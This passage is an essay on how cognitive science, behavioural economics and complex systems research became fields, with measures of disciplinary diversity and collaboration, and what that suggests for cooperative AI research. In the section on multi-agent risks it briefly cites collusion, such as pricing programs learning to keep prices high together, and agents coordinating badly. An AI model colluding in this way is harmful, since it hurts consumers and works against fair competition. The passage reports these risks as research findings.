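# How past interdisciplinary fields formed, and what that predicts for cooperative AI research

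## The three earlier fields and cooperative AI

An interdisciplinary field is a body of research in which people from several academic disciplines combine their concepts and methods to answer shared questions. Cognitive science, behavioural economics and complex systems research are three examples from the second half of the twentieth century. Each began with a small group of researchers whose subject did not fit within one university department. They had to find or create the funding, meetings, journals, students and posts that researchers in an ordinary department take for granted. The three fields had quite different outcomes.

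Cooperative AI is a much younger attempt to form an interdisciplinary field. It studies how artificial agents and people can achieve joint benefits, and what goes wrong when they interact. Its founders published their programme in 2020 and hoped from the start to draw on economics, psychology and political science as well as computer science. The three older fields faced a similar task and have had decades to succeed or fail at it, so their histories may show what helps such a field form.

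### Disciplines, and work that crosses them

A discipline is a field of research whose members train, hire and judge one another through their own degrees, posts and journals. An economics department, for example, teaches undergraduates, awards doctorates and fills most of its vacancies with people who hold economics doctorates, and they send their papers to journals that other economists edit. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs (2014), in *New book — In Defense of Disciplines*, compares disciplines to occupations for this reason. History departments have largely hired people with history degrees in recent decades, though no law requires a licence to practise history. According to Jacobs, ideas move easily between disciplines, but disciplines mostly hire their own members. Interdisciplinary centres and institutes outnumber departments at major American research universities, yet they typically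 have no control over faculty hiring.

In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines study the same subject separately. *In Defense of Disciplines* (Jacobs, 2013) gives the example of schooling, about which psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, political scientists, economists and education school faculty have all had much to say. An economist can estimate how much an extra year of school adds to wages while a psychologist tests how children learn to read, and neither needs the other's methods.

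Interdisciplinary work combines concepts or methods from different disciplines in one piece of research. The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) adds that the combination should aim to advance fundamental understanding or solve problems beyond the scope of a single discipline. For example, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, published in 1979, by taking economists' standard formula for choice under risk and rewriting its terms to fit what people did in experiments. The theory depended on both the formula and the experiments.

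Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Cross-Disciplinary Research on Learning and Instruction* notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of either term, and describes interdisciplinary research as a spectrum that runs from borrowing another discipline's method to building a framework valid across several. *Interdisciplinary optimism?* points out that some writers use the two words interchangeably. The word "interdisciplinary" in a research centre's name is therefore weak evidence about the kind of work it does.

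Scholars also disagree about why new fields are needed. In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that disciplines pull their members towards a few central topics, so the topics between disciplines are neglected. He wanted specialties to overlap like the scales of a fish. Other contributors to the same volume, including the psychologist Stanley Milgram, argued that several disciplines already worked on any interesting problem, and that the danger was one of them shutting the others out. Jacobs sides with Milgram, partly because of the example of schooling and partly because Campbell never listed the neglected topics. The founders of a new field would need to recruit researchers to neglected topics if Campbell is right, but if Milgram is right, they would need to give existing researchers a common vocabulary and a reason to read each other's work.

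### Three foundings

Cognitive science began as an attempt to explain the mind as a system that processes information. People in the field often date it to a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in September 1956. There Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that proved theorems in logic, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the statistical models of the day could not describe English grammar, and the psychologist George Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller and Jerome Bruner opened a Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard in 1960. The British researcher Christopher Longuet-Higgins coined the name "cognitive science" in 1973. A journal of that name followed in 1977, and the Cognitive Science Society held its first meeting in California in 1979. By then the founders wanted psychology, linguistics, computer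 science, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience to contribute to a joint account of perception, memory, language and reasoning.

Behavioural economics began in the 1970s with the narrower aim of replacing economists' assumptions about how people decide, while keeping the field's questions and much of its mathematics. Standard economic theory described people as if they weighed probabilities consistently and held stable preferences. Kahneman and Tversky, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran experiments in which people departed from that description in predictable ways. They summarised the errors of judgement in *Science* in 1974 and published prospect theory in 1979 in *Econometrica*, a journal that economists read. Richard Thaler, a young economist, had been collecting examples of behaviour that standard theory ruled out when he came across their work. He spent a year near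 them at Stanford and in 1980 applied prospect theory to consumers' choices. Kahneman shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 with the experimental economist Vernon Smith; Tversky had died in 1996. Thaler won the prize in 2017.

Complex systems research is the study of wholes made of many interacting parts, such as markets, ecosystems and brains, whose behaviour is hard to work out from the parts alone. Its best-known home is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. *Conception to birth*, John German's history on the institute's website, relies on the founders' memories. It traces the idea to the summer of 1956, when the chemist George Cowan spoke about entropy and human society to intellectuals gathered in Aspen, Colorado. In 1982 Cowan began holding weekly talks about large problems in science with senior colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The founders incorporated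 the institute in May 1984, at first as the Rio Grande Institute. The plan was to study social questions with methods from physics, computing and biology, in an institute that would award its own doctorates and have no departments. That autumn some 60 invited guests attended two workshops entitled "Emerging Syntheses in Science". Cowan wrote of the invitations, "We were picking the people, not the topics," and there was little agreement on what to study.

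### The origin and aim of cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a long research agenda, is the founding document of cooperative AI. Its eight authors worked at the University of Oxford, the University of Waterloo and the AI company DeepMind, and they prepared it for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They asked for a precise scope because they feared that the name would otherwise come to cover every related idea about beneficial AI.

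Biologists, economists, political scientists and psychologists already study cooperation, as do several branches of computer science. Dafoe and colleagues argued for a new field because they thought these groups were missing useful conversations with one another, for lack of a common problem, a shared theory and vocabulary, and enough deliberate efforts to bring them together. They called the field a bet that such conversations would be productive. In the terms above, they were proposing to turn multidisciplinary work on cooperation into interdisciplinary work.

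Four of the eight, joined by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, put the argument to a wider audience in a commentary in *Nature* in May 2021. They argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, so somebody would have to work on it directly, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The commentary also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with an initial commitment of $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The nonprofit is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The foundation's stated mission is to support research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, to everyone's benefit. Its listed trustees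 include four of the commentary's six signatories, Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz and Thore Graepel, so the people who wrote the research programme have also had a large say in funding it.

### Why safe single agents may not be enough

Most research on AI safety concerns one AI system and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The usual aim is alignment, meaning that the system acts according to its principal's values and preferences. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, in contrast to the "horizontal" problem of several principals who want different things. An agent can pass every vertical test and still take part in a bad result, as a small example shows.

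Suppose two companies each have an AI agent that uses a shared computing service, which slows down when customers overload it. Each agent can limit its use or take as much as it can. In each cell below, the first number is the value to company A and the second is the value to company B.

| | B restrains | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agent A does better for its principal by grabbing, whatever B does. If B restrains itself, grabbing brings company A 5 instead of 3, and if B grabs, grabbing brings 1 instead of 0. The table is symmetrical, so the same reasoning holds for B. Both agents grab, and each company gets 1 when it could have had 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Neither agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed, so an engineer who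 tested each one alone, checking only whether it served its own company, would find nothing to repair. Making either agent more faithful to its principal would not help.

Changing the situation can lead both agents to show restraint. If agent A makes a binding promise, which B can verify, to restrain itself if and only if B does, then B must choose between 3 and 1 and restrains itself. Repetition can work too. Let *p* be the probability that the agents will meet for another round, and suppose each restrains itself until the other grabs, then grabs in every later round. Lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − *p*) to each company on average. An agent that grabs at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) on average. Restraint does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. Repetition does not protect agents that meet only once or cannot recognise each other when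 they meet again. Economics, law and political science have long studied binding promises, reputations and lasting relationships, which is a large part of why the founders of cooperative AI wanted those disciplines involved.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) claim in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report the foundation published, that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may produce disastrous outcomes together. By "aligned" they mean loyal to a principal, though they acknowledge a broader sense in which an aligned system does what is good. An agent aligned in the broader sense that counted both companies' interests equally would compare the totals of 6, 5 and 2 and choose restraint. The dilemma arises to the extent that companies buy agents to serve themselves, as most buyers probably do. A single agent acting for both companies would avoid the game, but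 somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each company's wishes.

A payoff table can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. Experiments with real models also reveal a different kind of failure. In one demonstration, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated road scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2. The agents had the same goal and each followed a good rule, so the failure was one of coordination, not conflicting interests. However, the experimenters had deliberately given them conflicting rules, and the models were already old.

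Cooperation among machines can also be unwelcome. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a separate danger, for instance when pricing programs that should compete learn to keep prices high together. Interest in such hazards has begun to spread beyond the people who first named them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives multi-agent risks their own category and cites the 2025 report for the factors behind them. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) cites the founding papers of cooperative AI alongside work by John Darley and Bibb Latané, the psychologists who studied why bystanders in a crowd fail to help. The 2020 agenda was meant to encourage this kind of reading across disciplines, though one reference list is weak evidence that a field has formed.

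### When scientific movements succeed

A field needs more than a good problem to form. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) offer an account of what else it takes. Their account suits these cases because it treats a new line of research as something like a social movement. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from other scholars. They compared movements that succeeded with movements that failed and drew out four propositions.

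They argue first that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main tendencies of their day. A famous critic is harder to ignore, and the complaint usually contains the first statement of the problem the movement wants to solve. Dafoe and colleagues complained that machine learning had concentrated on two-player contests such as chess and Go, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. The Santa Fe founders fit this pattern less well. The physicist David Pines, one of the founders, told German "We weren't disillusioned" and thought that later accounts had exaggerated their unhappiness with universities.

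Frickel and Gross next propose that a movement is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to resources. These include employment, intellectual prestige and access to rare equipment or data as well as grants, so the proposition covers both the money that starts a field and the jobs that keep people in it. A foundation can pay for five years of workshops without creating any permanent posts, and Jacobs's point about hiring suggests that such posts are scarcer than grants.

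The third proposition is that a movement is more likely to succeed the more it can use settings where its members spend time with possible recruits. The summary in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, lists laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments as such settings. In a field, these are its meetings and training programmes. The 1984 workshops in Santa Fe were an early example. Pines recalled that about nine in ten of those invited accepted, and several later became important contributors.

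Success also depends on framing, which means presenting a field's ideas in a way that addresses the concerns of the people its members want to persuade. An economist, a psychologist and a computer scientist have different concerns, so a new field may have to argue its case differently to each or find a common model that all three accept. Framing therefore affects which shared problem the field chooses and whether established disciplines and their journals accept the newcomers. The name "cooperative AI" is an example of framing. Dafoe and colleagues preferred it to labels such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" because those did not convey the social purpose of the research.

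Muehlhauser (2014), introducing the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, described the propositions as a starting point drawn from promising case studies, not from a comprehensive survey. Frickel agreed that case studies are not designed to produce general knowledge, and wanted the next step to be comparisons across disciplines, countries and decades. Understanding Society objects that "general theory" is too grand a title for a list of helpful conditions that includes little about how particular institutions or networks bring about change. The objection is fair, because the finding that resources help leaves open which resources are needed, in what amounts and at what stage. It is also unclear whether cooperative AI meets the definition, since a programme that came partly from a leading AI company and soon had $15 million in funding has not obviously met much resistance.

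The theory does not cover whether a movement's findings are true, so a field could satisfy all four propositions and still rest on results that other laboratories cannot reproduce. Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support for them. In this theory, "success" covers winning adherents, gaining prestige and reaching some institutional stability, and a movement may achieve one of these without the others.

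## What became of the three fields, and how to measure it

Researchers can judge whether an interdisciplinary field has formed by looking at where its authors work, whom they cite, what its professors studied and how many institutes carry its name. These measures can conflict, and much of the disagreement about what became of the three fields is about which ones to use. Complex systems research, for example, gained dozens of institutes but few doctoral programmes.

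### Measuring diversity and collaboration

A list of the disciplines present in a field is a poor guide to its mix, because one philosopher among fifty psychologists is enough to put philosophy on the list. Rao–Stirling diversity, a common measure in studies of science, takes account of the size of each discipline's share and of how much the disciplines differ:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two disciplines, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, from 0 (practically the same) to 1 (nothing in common). The sum covers all pairs of different disciplines and counts each pair twice, once in each order.

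Suppose psychologists write 80% of a journal's papers, linguists 10% and computer scientists 10%, and the distance between any two disciplines is 1. Psychology and linguistics contribute 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 twice, psychology and computer science contribute the same, and linguistics and computer science contribute 0.01 twice, so the score is 0.34. If each discipline wrote a third of the papers, the score would be 0.67. With all distances at 1, the score is the probability that two papers drawn at random come from different disciplines.

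Distances matter when some of the disciplines are closely related. If psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers each wrote a third of the papers, and the distance between psychology and neuroscience were only 0.2, the score would fall from 0.67 to 0.49. Researchers usually estimate distances from citations, treating disciplines as far apart if their journals seldom cite the same work.

A whole journal can score high even if none of its papers combines disciplines. For example, a journal in which psychologists cite only psychology, linguists only linguistics and computer scientists only computer science, in equal numbers, scores 0.67 when its references are pooled. So does a journal in which every paper draws equally on all three disciplines. When each paper is scored separately, the first journal gets 0 and the second still gets 0.67. *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*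 (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) borrows a similar distinction from the philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt, who separated the breadth of individual works and scientists from the breadth of a field. Most of the available figures on cognitive science describe whole journals, so they can show that one discipline dominates but are weaker evidence about integration.

Collaboration is another sign that separate groups have joined. Researchers map it by drawing a dot for each author and a line between any two who have written a paper together. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, mapped eight scientific fields this way from their beginnings to maturity. The young fields consisted of small, unconnected groups. As a field developed, a "giant component" appeared, a large network in which a chain of co-authors connects any two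 members. Fields they called pathological seem never to reach this stage, even with hundreds of publications and many authors, so a rising number of papers is not enough to show that the separate groups have joined.

The number of links can also grow faster than the number of authors, which network researchers call densification. The usual formula is

E = A N^α

where N is the number of authors, E is the number of links, and A is a constant for the field. If α is 1, links grow in step with authors and the average author always has the same number of collaborators. If α is 1.2, ten times the authors brings 10^1.2, or about 16, times the links. A field that began with 100 authors and 150 links would have about 2,380 links by the time it had 1,000 authors, and the average author would have nearly five collaborators instead of three. To estimate α, a researcher plots the logarithm of E against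 the logarithm of N for successive years and measures the slope.

The formula is better than plain density, the fraction of all possible links that exist. Density falls as a network grows, even if every member keeps the same number of links. This problem affects Abburu and Mukherjee's comparison of keyword networks. They found a density of 0.0009 for papers from the Cognitive Science Society's conference and 0.0014 for two psychology journals, and suggested that the conference concentrated on separate topics and methods. However, the average keyword had about eight links in both networks. The conference network was less dense only because it had more keywords, 8,790 against 5,695.

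Densification can have causes other than researchers coming to share ideas. *A Model of Densifying Collaboration Networks* (2021) reports that collaborations also grow faster than the size of research institutions, at rates that differ between institutions, so a field could densify because its members moved to larger universities. It could also densify because publishing habits changed, for instance if economists who used to write alone began to write in threes. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) describes the 2009 study and a 2015 successor as finding common patterns across fields with very different publishing practices, which makes it less likely that habits explain everything. But the formula doesn't take account of the collaborators' disciplines. Ten thousand psychologists who worked only with one another could produce a giant component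 and a high α, so a researcher studying an interdisciplinary field also needs a measure of diversity.

### Cognitive science: absorbed, or never meant to be one thing?

*What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to measure how one of the three fields turned out. It interprets the founders' goal as a single science with a cohesive subject, complementary methods and integrated theories, and looks for signs of one in author affiliations, citations, professors' doctoral training and undergraduate curricula.

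They examined author affiliations in the 1,020 articles that *Cognitive Science*, the Cognitive Science Society's main journal, had published since 2000. Psychology departments were heavily overrepresented, and fewer than one in ten affiliations were with a cognitive science department or programme. They also identified the journals that *Cognitive Science* cited and those that cited it in 2000, 2007 and 2014, and grouped them by the similarity of their citation patterns. They concluded that psychology had essentially absorbed the field.

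The evidence from universities was also discouraging. Only a handful of departments had ever awarded doctorates in cognitive science. Most of their professors had trained in the older disciplines, whereas professors of mathematics or linguistics normally train in their own. None of the cognitive science professors had a background in anthropology, although the founders had counted it among the field's six disciplines.

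Undergraduate degrees in cognitive science had little in common. Among 33 North American institutions that offered one, only eight required more than half of the coursework to be explicitly about cognitive science. Eighteen required a quarter or less, and seven required none. No discipline appeared in the core requirements of more than 80% of the institutions, and anthropology appeared in none. Goldrick's (2025) slides, *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*, reproduce these findings and describe one programme without its own department. Its students had to take 14 courses, including two compulsory courses specifically for them, and it had the equivalent of half a dedicated faculty member.

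Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science, unlike biochemistry, had failed to become a coherent interdisciplinary field. In their account, psychologists did not drive the other disciplines out. Researchers in those disciplines gradually lost interest in explaining the mind as a computer that manipulates representations, and cognitive psychologists stayed because that idea suited them best.

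Several cognitive scientists replied in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, the society's second journal. In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) "What happened to cognitive science?"*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) argued that the criteria did not fit the nature of the field, which they considered thriving in research and education. Others accepted most of the data but disputed the conclusion.

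The psychologist Dedre Gentner asked two of the society's founders, Donald Norman and Allan Collins, whether they had intended a unified science. Norman said he had never expected "a single coherent view of cognition" and that physics and biology lacked such unity too. Collins recalled thinking only that artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues and that a journal about the connections would be useful. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, compared the field to speakers of six languages who meet to solve a common problem. Each learns one or two of the others' languages, and nobody expects the six to merge. Gentner thought a fixed theory would have done harm. When researchers in the 1980s began to model thought with artificial neural networks instead of symbols, they met fierce opposition, but the journal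 and the conference were open to their work.

Norman and Collins were recalling their intentions forty years later, after Gentner had sent them the critical article, so their answers are limited evidence of what the founders as a group had wanted. The 1978 report to the Sloan Foundation, an early funder, stated that a common research objective had brought the field into existence, but a common objective does not require a common theory. Milkowski and Hohol (2021), in *Explanations in Cognitive Science*, take the middle position that cognitive science needs at least some effort at integration to survive but can do without a single view of cognition.

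By Gentner's standard, a student who takes courses in psychology, linguistics and computer science, with few labelled "cognitive science", is learning several of the field's languages. Such a degree is poor evidence of a new discipline, but it could be good preparation for the kind of field Gentner describes. The lack of any shared core is harder to defend, since two graduates might have no language in common.

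In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* (2019), the psychologist Christian Schunn criticised the citation analysis by Núñez and colleagues. Their analysis used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every journal on its own and repeatedly joins the most similar journals or groups until all of them form one tree. Each journal ends up on a single branch, so if a journal took 40% of its references from psychology, 30% from linguistics and 30% from computer science, the tree might place it with psychology and omit its links to the other two. Schunn argued that a tree is the wrong shape for an interdisciplinary field, whose journals should connect to several disciplines at once. The larger groups had joined only at high levels of dissimilarity, which suggested that the tree fitted the data badly. The method was also likely to favour psychology, because psychologists wrote most of the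 papers and tend to cite the literature they know.

Schunn also noticed a trend that counts against absorption. Between 2000 and 2014, the core cognitive science journals became more distinct as a group and moved further from traditional cognitive psychology journals. This is a strong objection to the citation indicator, but it does not affect the evidence about professors and degrees.

Schunn argued that this variety may be sensible. No department can cover six disciplines well, so one builds on linguistics and another on neuroscience, and a cut in neuroscience funding then doesn't hurt them all. Schunn also argued that cognitive psychology might fail a test of consensus, since cognitive psychologists still disagree about whether people forget because memories decay or because other memories interfere. Both points are reasonable, but Schunn gave no evidence that departments had specialised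 for these reasons, and without such evidence almost any lack of agreement could be explained as a strategy.

Andrea Bender, a researcher with a background in anthropology, argued that Núñez and colleagues had looked at the wrong journal. She looked instead at *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which began in 2009 and publishes groups of articles on chosen subjects. For *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019), she searched the titles and keywords of the journal's 442 topic articles from its first ten years. Thirty-seven dealt explicitly with anthropology or archaeology, and another 18 dealt with culture or used anthropological methods. Together these made up 12% of the articles. Nearly a third of the journal's 42 topics included some anthropology.

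Bender's count shows that the field has room for anthropologists, but it is weaker evidence of how many take part unprompted. The journal's editors recruit work from outside the mainstream, and the topic with the most articles was about the role of anthropology in cognitive science. Bender's points about measurement are stronger. The American Psychological Association has more than 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association about 10,000, so equal shares were never likely. Anthropologists also publish much of their work in books. One article in *Cognitive Science* cited 51 sources, over half of them anthropological. Only two of the 51 had appeared in anthropology journals, so a count of cited journals would miss nearly all of that influence.

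Gentner, Schunn and Bender all agreed with Núñez and colleagues that psychologists dominate. Gentner had counted the papers in the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* in each decade, a small sample, and found that psychologists wrote about a quarter in 1978 and over half in 2008. If a journal covers six disciplines and the distance between each pair is set to 1, its diversity can reach 0.83 when psychology's share is a quarter, but only 0.70 when it is half. Gentner also reports a larger analysis by Richard Cooper of the disciplines that authors named when they submitted papers. Psychology fell slightly, from 78.0% of submissions in 2002–2006 to 70.7% in 2015–2019, while artificial intelligence and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. These percentages aren't comparable with Gentner's shares because they add up to more than 100, evidently because authors could name several disciplines.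 The fall in computer science matters most, since two of the journal's four founders worked in artificial intelligence.

Abburu and Mukherjee compared cognitive science with psychology, using papers from 2012 to 2022. The first author worked in a psychology department for 57% of articles in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, 50% of papers at the society's conference, and 59% of articles in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. These figures are conservative because the count left out mixed departments such as "Psychological and Brain Sciences". Eight of the ten most common keywords were the same in the cognitive science and psychology journals. The main difference was that cognitive scientists put more weight on computational models. Abburu and Mukherjee also cite two studies from 2022 that found growing interdisciplinarity, so the trend is disputed.

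The two sets of journals may be similar because psychologists took over cognitive science, or because they adopted its approach. Abburu and Mukherjee report Cooper's view that cognitive psychology is turning into cognitive science, and Gentner credits cognitive science with making it acceptable for psychologists to propose theories of internal mental structures and build elaborate computational models. If that is right, part of the apparent absorption comes from cognitive science's influence on psychology. That influence would not explain why computer scientists and anthropologists became scarce.

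### Complex systems research: many institutes, few doctorates

The fullest evidence on complex systems research comes from *Complexity sciences*, by the sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni, which draws on 198 interviews with 170 people in Europe and the United States, including 115 complexity scientists. Li Vigni also visited about a dozen laboratories and read institutional archives, including 40 issues of the bulletin that the Santa Fe Institute published between 1986 and 2014. Li Vigni tested whether the field could reproduce itself as a discipline does.

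The field grew quickly by one measure, the number of complexity institutes around the world. The yearly averages below are calculated from Li Vigni's approximate counts.

| Period | Institutes at the start | Institutes at the end | Average added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1994 | about 2 | just over 10 | 0.6 |
| 1994–2001 | 10 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 2001–2005 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| 2005–2010 | 40 | 60 | 4 |

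Li Vigni thinks the boom of the early 2000s was very likely due to the success of network theory, the mathematical study of how the parts of a system connect. The number of centres levelled off after 2010 and has probably begun to fall, since some have closed.

The total overstates how much the institutes had in common. Some copied the Santa Fe Institute closely, including its reliance on private donors. Others shared its ideas but were publicly funded, or housed theorists and practitioners together, which Santa Fe did not. A few were older than Santa Fe and had adopted only some of its features. Some institutes used the label mainly because it suited a mixed team, and there were public centres rooted in statistical physics whose members often ignored Santa Fe and sometimes despised it. Most institutes had few resident researchers. Their other affiliates came for a short stay or for a few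 weeks each year, so sixty such institutes amount to far less than sixty university departments.

Training lagged well behind, with many introductory books on complexity but few university courses. Doctoral programmes are rare, and master's degrees are somewhat more common. Only six of the 115 complexity scientists still supported a separate discipline, and five of those six were what Li Vigni calls scientific entrepreneurs, people who raise money and build institutions for the field. A French geographer told Li Vigni, "I don't feel more complexity scientist than geographer". In the mid-1990s, the Santa Fe Institute had officially given up its search for a general theory of complexity.

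Li Vigni proposed the term "scientific platform" for a field of this kind. A platform is a meeting place for specialties that share tools and a label, pursue common or parallel aims, and remain part of their own disciplines. Many of the researchers who use it are in the minority within their disciplines. Quantitative geographers, for example, took up simulation and methods from physics while some of their colleagues dismissed digital methods as reductionist or useless for theory. In the 2000s, a few physicists used similar methods to found computational epidemiology, the forecasting of epidemics by computer. Public health practitioners were slow to accept these physicists as peers, but some gradually gained acceptance because their models succeeded. Both groups drew tools and allies from complexity science for their work in other fields.

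A loose definition helps hold such an alliance together. A "complex system" can be a cell, an ant colony or a financial market, and a stricter definition would exclude some members. The shared tools are almost all computational, partly for practical reasons. *Computing complex systems* (Li Vigni, 2025) reports from archival research that the Santa Fe Institute had little money for facilities and had to settle in a residential area on the edge of town. Neighbours and the local administration then prevented it from building experimental laboratories they feared might be noxious.

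The interviews are limited evidence because Li Vigni chose people largely through two institutes, in Santa Fe and Paris, and did not ask members of an established discipline the same questions. Many physicists might also describe themselves by their specialty first. The scarcity of doctoral programmes is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how people describe themselves.

### Behavioural economics: a larger share of economics

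For years the evidence that behavioural economics had succeeded was mostly prizes, appointments and remarks in survey articles. In *The Rise of Behavioural Economics*, Geiger (2015) considered such evidence anecdotal and examined the academic literature, especially the leading mainstream journals, to see whether the field had become relatively more important. A count of papers alone would not show this, because economists publish more than they used to. If behavioural papers went from 50 out of 5,000 to 100 out of 10,000, their number would double but their share would stay at 1%.

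Geiger found that the figures generally supported the usual account of the field's rise. Jensen's *Maps of behavioral economics* cites later work by Geiger that reports a dramatic increase since the mid-2000s, in both number and share, and notes that specialists in the field hold posts at the world's most prestigious universities. The increase came about 25 years after Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, so someone counting papers in the 1990s might have judged the field minor.

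A growing share shows that economists are paying attention to the field, but not whether it has remained a separate specialty or merged with the rest of economics. If it had merged completely, a count based on the label might even fall, because economists would routinely assume that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain and would see no need to call their papers behavioural.

The way economists talk shows signs of a merger between behavioural economics and neoclassical economics, the standard theory of rational choice. Behavioral Scientist's *We're All Behavioral Economists Now* (2017), published the day Thaler's Nobel prize was announced, observed that economists on both sides often made a point of playing down their differences. Several economists had gone further and argued that standard theory could absorb behavioural factors, so behavioural economics would not remain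 a separate field for much longer. Angner (2019), in *We're all behavioral economists now*, agreed that a synthesis might be near but thought it was behavioural in character. In this account, neoclassical economists had converted to behavioural economics, and the behavioural research programme had reached its goal.

The philosopher and economist Don Ross (2023) disputed what he saw as an announcement that a revolution had triumphed. In *Behavioral Economics*, an address to the American Economic Association, Thaler (2016) had already called it a mistake to describe the field's rise as a paradigm shift. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the old theory survived, which matters less for the institutional outcome. Whether economists converted to the new ideas or merely borrowed from them, the people who do this work increasingly hold posts in economics and publish in its journals.

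Economists accepted the version of behavioural economics that required them to change least. Geiger, following the historian Esther-Mirjam Sent, separates an "old" behavioural economics from the "new" one of Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler. The old version included Herbert Simon, who rejected the assumption that people choose the best available option. He thought they search only until they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. It also included George Katona, who used surveys to explain consumer spending and hardly referred to standard theory. Neither approach caught on with mainstream economists. Researchers in the new tradition typically altered one assumption at a time and kept the rest of the standard model. Simon had already moved to a psychology department when he won the Nobel prize in 1978, and in the mid-1980s he rejected the new programme as well. A count of papers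 under the heading "behavioural economics" does not show that one branch flourished while another stayed on the margin.

Absorption has also been uneven across economics. Haldar (2023) writes that macroeconomists, who study whole economies, have largely ignored the behavioural trend, apparently because they believe that individual quirks cancel out. This is true only of errors that don't lean in one direction. If 1,000 people each misjudge a price by £10, and each is equally likely to guess too high or too low, their average error will typically be only about 30p. If they all guess too high, it will be £10. Many of the errors in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments ran in one direction, so they would not average out.

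### Discipline, absorption and platform

The three histories suggest three possible outcomes for an interdisciplinary field. It can become a discipline, last as a platform, or be absorbed, meaning that its results and people become a normal part of one parent discipline.

None of the three fields has fully become a discipline. Cognitive science has come closest, but even its few doctoral departments rely mostly on professors who trained in other fields. Economics has fairly clearly absorbed behavioural economics, at least outside macroeconomics. Complex systems research fits the description of a platform well, as expected, since Li Vigni devised the term to describe it.

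Cognitive science is harder to classify. Núñez and colleagues regard it as absorbed by psychology. Li Vigni guesses that it is a platform, though a better established one than complexity, and says that only new fieldwork could confirm this. If it is a platform, linguists, computer scientists and anthropologists should keep coming and going, whereas if psychology has absorbed it, they should leave and not return. Submissions from computer science halved, which suggests absorption, but the articles that Bender counted show that anthropologists still contribute when invited. The field may well be part of psychology in its main journal and a platform elsewhere.

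How good an outcome is depends on what the field's founders wanted. The founders of behavioural economics wanted to change how economists describe decisions, so becoming part of economics came close to their goal. The founders at Santa Fe planned an institute that would award its own doctorates, and a platform falls well short of that. If the founders of cognitive science hoped to unite six disciplines, as Núñez and colleagues believe, its absorption into psychology would be a failure. It would be a smaller loss if they mainly wanted useful exchanges between neighbouring disciplines, as Norman and Collins remember, because one result of those exchanges is that some psychologists now build computational models.

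## Whether the findings held up

Academic posts, institutes and journals show how established a field is, but not whether its results are right. Complexity institutes multiplied in the early 2000s partly because of a claim about networks that later looked much weaker. Neural networks, by contrast, flourished after most of the work on them had moved from cognitive science to computer science.

Replicating a study means repeating it with new data. A successful replication makes it less likely that the original finding was a fluke, but it does not show that the finding generalises to other people, other settings or, in research on AI agents, other models. Behavioural economics has the best evidence on both replication and generalisation, because economists have repeated its experiments and governments have tried its ideas on millions of people.

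### Eighteen economics experiments

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They took every laboratory study from 2011 to 2014 that compared separate groups of people, and retested the most important significant result in each. Some covered central topics in behavioural economics, such as reference points, and others covered contracts, auctions or money. The team published its plans in advance and recruited enough participants for at least a 90% chance of detecting each effect, if it was as large as originally reported.

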